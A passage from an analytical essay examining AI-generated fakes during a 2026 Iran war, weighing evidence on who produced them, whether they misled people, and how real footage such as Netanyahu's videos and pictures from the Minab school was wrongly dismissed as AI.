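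According to the report, content from fake accounts generated about 18 million "potential views", an eighth of the 145 million total, and 81% of the accounts were presumably genuine. These figures don't support the report's conclusion, which attributes the 145 million views to a campaign by "tens of thousands of fake accounts". Fake accounts can also increase the reach of other people's posts by liking and commenting on them, and the 18 million wouldn't include those views. But potential views usually measure how many people *could* have seen something, so the true figure may be lower.

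It's also unclear how much of this material was made with AI. Cyabra's summary calls the 37,000 items "AI-generated or manipulated narratives", but another page describes them as content promoting Iran's narrative, which could include sincere messages of support with no picture.

Cyabra cites identical videos and captions, recurring hashtags and sudden bursts of posts as signs of coordination. One burst reached 1,053 posts at 07:00 UTC on 5 March, compared with an average of about 190 items an hour, but breaking news can also cause such spikes. Cyabra links the campaign to Iran because it used the hashtag #israelterroriststate and the message that Iran is winning, both of which Cyabra had seen in Iran-linked campaigns in 2024. Ordinary supporters of Iran could easily use both.

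In its second study, Cyabra followed 47 accounts that had over 40 million views by 23 March. One had posted humorous AI clips before the war, then switched to war content and collected 17 million views. Cyabra calls this account a "sleeper agent". That may be right, but someone who makes AI clips for a living would probably have switched to the war too.

There is better evidence that Iran ran covert accounts. Murray and Linvill (2026), in *From Texas to Tehran*, tie at least 62 accounts to Iran's Revolutionary Guards. The accounts posed as people in places such as Texas, Chile and Scotland, and posted about issues like immigration and Scottish independence before switching to Iran's cause after 28 February. *In an asymmetrical war, Iran seeks an edge with its information war*, by Myers, Hsu and Thompson, reports that some of their posts copied Western influencers word for word. A network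 can do all this without making AI videos.

Myers and colleagues also report a pattern described by the analysis company Graphika, in which Iranian state television airs something misleading, influencers turn it into AI-made media, and bots linked to Russia and China spread the result. NewsGuard likewise found that the AI-doctored images in Iranian outlets often came from outside Iran. Iranian officials and state media did post AI fakes, including the Tehran Times satellite picture and an image of a child's bloody backpack from the embassy in Austria. But in the documented cases, the Iranian state more often passed fakes on than made them.

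Other people had their own reasons to make or share fakes. X's head of product said the motive was money in nearly all the cases his team saw. On EDMO's list of the four most widespread false stories in the EU in March, pro-Iran material came first. Pro-Israel or pro-US material, including AI pictures of Iranian officials hiding in women's clothes, came third. The Arizona Daily Star reported that a Russia-aligned operation impersonated intelligence agencies and news outlets. EDMO also describes AI videos, attributed to Russian propaganda, in which Ukrainian soldiers complain about troops going to the Persian Gulf. Nobody seems to have counted the AI fakes by who made them, so FDD's "majority" remains a guess.

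Coordinated campaigns were also common before AI fakes became common. Tuquero reports that Microsoft saw Iran's influence operations surge after 7 October 2023. *Israel-Hamas War on X* (2026) describes one campaign from that war in which accounts pasted the same text about a hospital explosion, with screenshots of headlines and statements. In June 2025, pro-Iran media, social media accounts and hacktivists mobilised again (Graphika's *Everything Everywhere All at Once Part 2*). On the other side, Citizen Lab's *We Say You Want a Revolution* (2025) found a covert network on X that promoted regime change in Iran and timed its posts closely to Israel's strikes on Evin prison. Such networks could operate without AI, and could add AI fakes to their output once the tools were good enough.

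### Lego men and film clips

The clearest evidence that the Iranian state paid for AI videos involves cartoons that hardly anyone would mistake for real. Explosive Media, a company in Iran, used AI to make pro-Iran cartoons in the style of Lego films, with Donald Trump as a character. Its spokesman first denied working for the government, then admitted to the BBC that the government was a "customer" (MyJoyOnline).

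The White House posted montages that combined real footage of strikes with clips from *Top Gun* and *Braveheart* and references to the video game *Wii Sports*. According to Emerson Brooking of the Atlantic Council, quoted by the Reuters Institute, the White House used AI only periodically. The montages may make war look like a game, but viewers aren't meant to mistake the film clips for footage of the war.

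The Lego-style cartoons and the White House montages are not AI fakes in the sense used here, and including them would barely change a count of distinct items. Explosive Media had released about ten Lego-style videos, according to Small Wars Journal, which would raise the New York Times's count of 110 by about 9%. A count of views could grow far more, because a few popular cartoons can get more views than dozens of obscure fakes.

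Mixing the two kinds also makes the fakes look more state-run than the evidence shows. If a report counts the cartoons with the fake missile strikes and then mentions Explosive Media's government customer, readers may assume the government paid for the fake strikes too.

Cyabra's material raises a similar problem. One of its examples comes from a TikTok account called "aitrendfun", a name that gave viewers at least a hint that the video was artificial. But that hint can disappear when someone reposts the video, so analysts would have to judge each post separately.

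### More countries to fake

Sara Qudah of the Committee to Protect Journalists told The Philadelphia Inquirer that no other war in modern history had involved direct attacks on so many countries. This gave people more places to set invented attacks. Cyabra found AI videos in which supposed Western vloggers film the destruction of Dubai. Much of the AI material about American aircraft carriers being hit was in Spanish.

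Some fakes also involved countries far from the fighting. Indian users saw deepfakes of their ministers taking sides. A fabricated post in which Britain's prime minister threatened to expel American forces from British bases got millions of views. A war between two countries would have provided fewer subjects for fakes like these, and fewer fact-checkers would have had a local reason to write about them.

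The war drew enormous attention. An analysis reported by Fox News found 98 million posts containing the word "Iran" between 28 February and 7 March. It also estimated 1.5 trillion "potential views", but that is about 180 for every person on Earth, too many to be a meaningful measure of attention.

But attention alone doesn't produce AI fakes. EDMO's members spent even more of their time on the invasion of Ukraine, but most of the early fakes about it were made without AI.

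The war's spread to the Gulf is a more plausible cause, because it brought world-famous targets and new filming bans. Counting how many of the 110 fakes the New York Times identified are set in the Gulf would give a rough upper limit on the effect of that spread. The true effect would be smaller, since some of the people who made fakes of the Burj Khalifa on fire would otherwise have made more fakes of Tel Aviv burning.

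## Did more AI fakes mean that more people were misled?

More AI fakes probably did mislead more people, but the number of people misled may have grown much more slowly than the number of fakes. No survey or experiment seems to have measured how many people believed AI fakes about the 2026 Iran war. The best evidence comes from tests with other pictures and from a few well-documented cases. In several of those cases, people made the opposite error and dismissed real footage as AI.

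### What a view doesn't show

The hundreds of millions of views that BBC Verify reported include views from people who laughed at a fake or immediately recognised it as one. Alexios Mantzarlis told the Reuters Institute that people could often recognise AI content if they paused, but that they usually scroll on with a quick impression. He thinks the content stays in the back of their minds "whether it is realistic or not". People who scroll on like this never decide whether a video is real, so it's hard to say whether they believe it.

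Some people share AI images and videos as jokes, such as the parody account's video of the Burj Khalifa, or as symbols, such as "All Eyes on Rafah". People can also mistake an AI picture for a photograph, such as the one of a father leading five children through Gaza's rubble, and still have an accurate view of the war.

Seeing the same fake several times may make it more believable. Guy Grinfeld and colleagues showed people real photographs and AI images, then mixed these with new pictures and asked whether each showed something real. According to Tel Aviv University's *TAU study highlights risks of using AI in visual media*, people found the pictures they had seen before more credible, whether or not AI had made them. The effect was stronger among people who were generally sceptical. The university doesn't say how large the effect was, so it can't be used to estimate how many people believed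 a fake because they had seen it repeatedly.

Comments aren't a reliable guide to belief either. Most of the comments that Mohamed coded under the fake recording of Sudan's army commander were distrustful, but some of the distrustful commenters thought the recording was genuine and objected only to the caption. This objection made up 16% of the themes in the distrustful comments.

### Tests of belief

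People are bad at spotting AI pictures even when they know to look for them. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025), 165 people tried to tell real photographs from AI images in 233 sessions of 20 images each. Their average accuracy was 54%, when guessing would give about 50%. Pavão chose difficult images, which presumably lowered the score, but people scrolling through war news aren't reminded that any picture might be AI.

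In a newer experiment, *Sure Enough to Share?* (2026) showed each of 973 people 18 silent video clips about health, the environment and entertainment, half of them AI-made. People who overestimated their ability to spot AI were more inclined to share the clips. Overconfidence may not be the cause, since confident people might share more of everything.

Only one small study seems to have used pictures of the Iran war. *Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk and Karahalios, 2026) describes an experimental social media feed in which people who post AI images explain how and why they used AI. Fifteen viewers each assessed nine posts about the conflict. Some approved of an explanation without trusting what the picture showed. This finding is useful for designing labels, but the participants knew that the study was about AI, so the study can't show how many people an unlabelled fake would deceive.

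Opinion polls mostly measure how confident people are that they can recognise AI fakes. Full Fact commissioned a YouGov poll in Britain at the end of March 2026, a month into the war. Only 3% of people said they found it very easy to tell whether an online video was genuine or AI-made, according to Newswav's *UK democracy under ‘immense strain’*. In the United States, Pew Research Center's *AI images blur reality of Iran war* (2026) cited earlier surveys about AI in general, in which relatively few Americans were highly confident that they could recognise it. Low confidence doesn't mean that people were fooled, and it could even protect them if it makes them check before they share.

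A better survey would ask about events instead of pictures. For example, it could ask whether Iran had sunk the USS Abraham Lincoln, and also about an equally dramatic event that nobody had claimed. Some people say yes to almost any such question, so the difference between the shares answering yes to each would give a rough estimate of how many people the false claim had reached and convinced. The survey still wouldn't separate people who had seen an AI image of the carrier from those who had seen an old photograph of another ship.

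### Does demand limit the damage?

Simon, Altay and Mercier argued in *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023) that fears about AI and misinformation were overblown because demand limits the effect of misinformation more than supply does. A falsehood has no effect until somebody sees it, and people's attention is limited. False stories were already easy to make and find, yet the average internet user consumed very few of them. A small group of very active users, who often had strong partisan views or little trust in institutions, accounted for most of the consumption. These people could already find what they wanted, so producing more of it shouldn't change much.

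They didn't expect better-quality fakes to change this, because Photoshop had long allowed people to make convincing fake pictures and most people rarely saw misleading content. They calculated that AI would have to raise the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times more than that of reliable content to tip the balance toward misinformation.

The Iran war supports part of this argument. People claiming that Iran had sunk an American carrier used AI images, a video game clip and photographs of other ships, so the story would have spread without AI. If an AI clip replaces an old one in somebody's feed, that person sees no more falsehood than before.

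But realistic video weakens the comparison with Photoshop, which could not produce footage of a crowd running from a burning skyscraper. Until recently, the supply of such fakes really was limited. *Between Concern and Epistemic Vigilance*, based on 2024 interviews with 45 news users in Mexico, the United States and Britain, found that they also saw lifelike AI video and audio as a break with the past. The interviews are evidence of their worries, but don't show whether fakes had misled them.

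A bigger problem is that people no longer have to look for misinformation to find it. X's "For You" feed showed people posts from the two pro-Iran networks that ISD studied, even if they didn't follow the accounts. A realistic video of Tel Aviv burning could matter more to someone who sees it by accident and has no strong view of the war than to someone who already wants Iran to win and may believe the city is burning without seeing a video.

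The estimate of 20 to 100 also depends on reliable news being plentiful. Simon and colleagues admit that most of their evidence comes from rich democracies with competitive media, and that AI might do more harm elsewhere. An Iranian with almost no internet access is in a very different situation from people in those countries. Even in a rich democracy, people want to know about a missile strike within minutes, before journalists have anything reliable to tell them.

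*Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) found that the large effects some people had predicted from AI in the 2024 elections did not happen. This finding is hard to apply to a war, because many voters know which party they prefer long before a campaign begins, while nobody has a settled opinion on whether a missile hit a particular airport an hour ago.

The demand argument probably still holds for beliefs about who is right or who should win, but it is weaker for beliefs about what has just happened.

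### Real footage called fake

In 2022, when AI video was still poor, people were making the opposite error of dismissing real media as fake. Twomey, Ching and colleagues (2023), in *Do deepfake videos undermine our epistemic trust?*, analysed 1,231 English, German and French tweets about deepfakes and the war in Ukraine. They found 60 that labelled real media as fake and only 11 that correctly identified a deepfake. They had searched for the word "deepfake", so this ratio doesn't apply to war footage in general. There were also very few deepfakes to identify at the time.

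Many of the accusations concerned a real video in which a glitch made Vladimir Putin's hand seem to pass through a microphone. Some users decided that Putin was ill or in hiding and that a deepfake had replaced him. In total, 155 of the tweets, about one in eight, dealt with conspiracy theories about deepfaked world leaders.

Warnings about fakes can make this worse. Twomey and colleagues cite an experiment in which training helped people identify deepfakes but reduced their ability to recognise real media by 9%.

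Saeed Ismail, a 22-year-old in Gaza who had fled his home in the north, was raising money online to feed his family when Bluesky users accused him of being an AI creation. He spent hours arguing that he existed. Alimardani and Rigot (2026) explain in *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* that the accusers had noticed garbled English embroidered on his blanket. Cheap textiles often carry such text, but garbled writing was also one of the best-known signs of an AI image.

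During the 12-day war of June 2025, many people online dismissed a real video of a strike on a busy Tehran street, which threw cars into the air, as AI-generated propaganda by the regime, according to Factnameh's article for EDMO. Others said that a real photograph of a body in Tehran came from Syria, but they didn't blame AI.

For people in Iran, such doubts could be dangerous. Alimardani and Rigot write that some Iranians assumed the authorities were exaggerating or inventing civilian deaths, until they saw for themselves what the strikes had done. Many also distrusted Israel's evacuation warnings, which were often vague or arrived at night, while AI-generated emergency alerts circulated alongside the real ones. Alimardani and Rigot do not estimate how many people reacted this way. They also trace much of the disbelief to decades of lies by the Iranian state, which would have left people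 suspicious even without AI.

Dismissing a real recording as AI-made doesn't always work. In July 2023 the Sudanese politician Mubarak Ardol claimed that an embarrassing but authentic recording of him was made with AI. Mohamed coded 105 of the most-liked comments under his statement and found that 91% distrusted it and 2% accepted it. Many commenters argued that AI couldn't yet imitate overlapping voices, inside jokes and local slang. That argument was reasonable in 2023 but much weaker by 2026, so the same excuse might work better now.

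### Netanyahu's six fingers

In the second week of the 2026 war, little information about the effects of Iranian strikes was coming out of Israel. Rumours that Benjamin Netanyahu was dead circulated alongside old videos of explosions, according to EBU Spotlight's *False claims of assassinations and fires*. Then people noticed what looked like a sixth finger on his hand in a press conference video. One post on X suggesting that the video was AI-generated and that he might be dead drew nearly five million views.

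The video was real, and the apparent extra finger was part of Netanyahu's palm in an odd light. He then posted a clip from a café in which he held up both hands. Sceptics asked why his cup was still full after a large sip. When he appeared in a third video with the American ambassador, they compared his ears with those in older pictures, Chopra reports.

Counting fingers was by then an outdated way to spot AI fakes. But Netanyahu's official account had posted a video with an AI voice, so suspicious viewers had a real example to cite.

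A detection tool made things worse by rating the café video "96.9 percent AI-generated", while other tools reached the opposite conclusion. The figure is only one program's score and doesn't mean there was a 3.1% chance that the video was real.

Anyone who wants a video to be fake can also keep trying detection tools until one labels it fake. If each tool wrongly flags 5% of real videos, and the tools make their mistakes independently, someone who tries five of them on a real video has about a 23% chance of at least one false alarm. When thousands of people test copies of a famous video that vary in quality, a false alarm becomes very likely. Fact-checkers use such tools too, and the one that Lead Stories used on the Burj Khalifa video was right. But a single score isn't reliable without other evidence, such as the original file or a second camera angle.

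Chatbots can mislead people in the same way. In June 2025, California's governor posted a photograph of National Guard members sleeping on a floor in Los Angeles. Some people asked ChatGPT about the photograph, and it told them the image was fake, Michigan Public reported.

The rumour about Netanyahu's death was one of the most successful falsehoods of the war. EDMO listed it second among the four false stories that circulated most widely in the EU in March. It spread largely through real videos, so a count of AI fakes would miss most of it. It also closely resembles the Putin rumour of four years earlier, which suggests that such stories don't depend on good AI tools.

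### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026 a strike hit an elementary school in the Iranian town of Minab. Alimardani and Rigot attribute the strike to the United States and say Iranian authorities reported around 170 deaths, including at least 110 schoolchildren. People made both kinds of error about the pictures that followed.

Days later, Iran's foreign minister posted a photograph of rows of small, freshly dug graves. Some opposition accounts in the Iranian diaspora immediately called it AI-generated, but investigators confirmed it was authentic. Alimardani told the Reuters Institute that people who dismissed images from Minab relied on impressions, such as the lighting being too good. Grok's answers to users also misidentified real footage of the damaged school as showing an attack in Pakistan or Afghanistan.

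An official Iranian account posted a picture of a child's backpack smeared with blood and dust. AFP found that it was very likely AI-generated. "Likely AI edited, but the meaning is real," one Reddit user wrote.

That user had a point, because the children really had died. But real photographs of the graves existed, so the fake backpack added no evidence and gave people who denied the deaths a fake to expose. It's unclear whether the backpack caused anyone to doubt the graves. The opposition accounts were already hostile to the Iranian government, and Simon and colleagues argue that partisanship and trust in the speaker matter more to such denials than the technology does. People denied the Bucha massacre in 2022 without blaming AI, which supports that argument.

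AI still makes denial easier, because someone can dismiss any number of pictures with one accusation. Donald Trump wrote that buildings and ships "that are shown to be on fire are not" and blamed AI. He was right that the USS Abraham Lincoln wasn't burning. But Iranian attacks did damage buildings, including at the American naval base in Bahrain, so anyone who took him literally would have rejected genuine pictures too.

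A claim that evidence is fake can be useful even if nobody believes it. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026), an article about the International Criminal Court, gives the example of a commander who claims that the audio in a video of him giving an unlawful order is a clone. The claim can help him procedurally even if it doesn't convince the judges. Doubt about evidence already makes extra work for investigators. Sam Dubberley of Human Rights Watch told the Reuters Institute that his team can identify obvious fakes quickly, but takes longer to establish what happened because of the doubt the fakes create.
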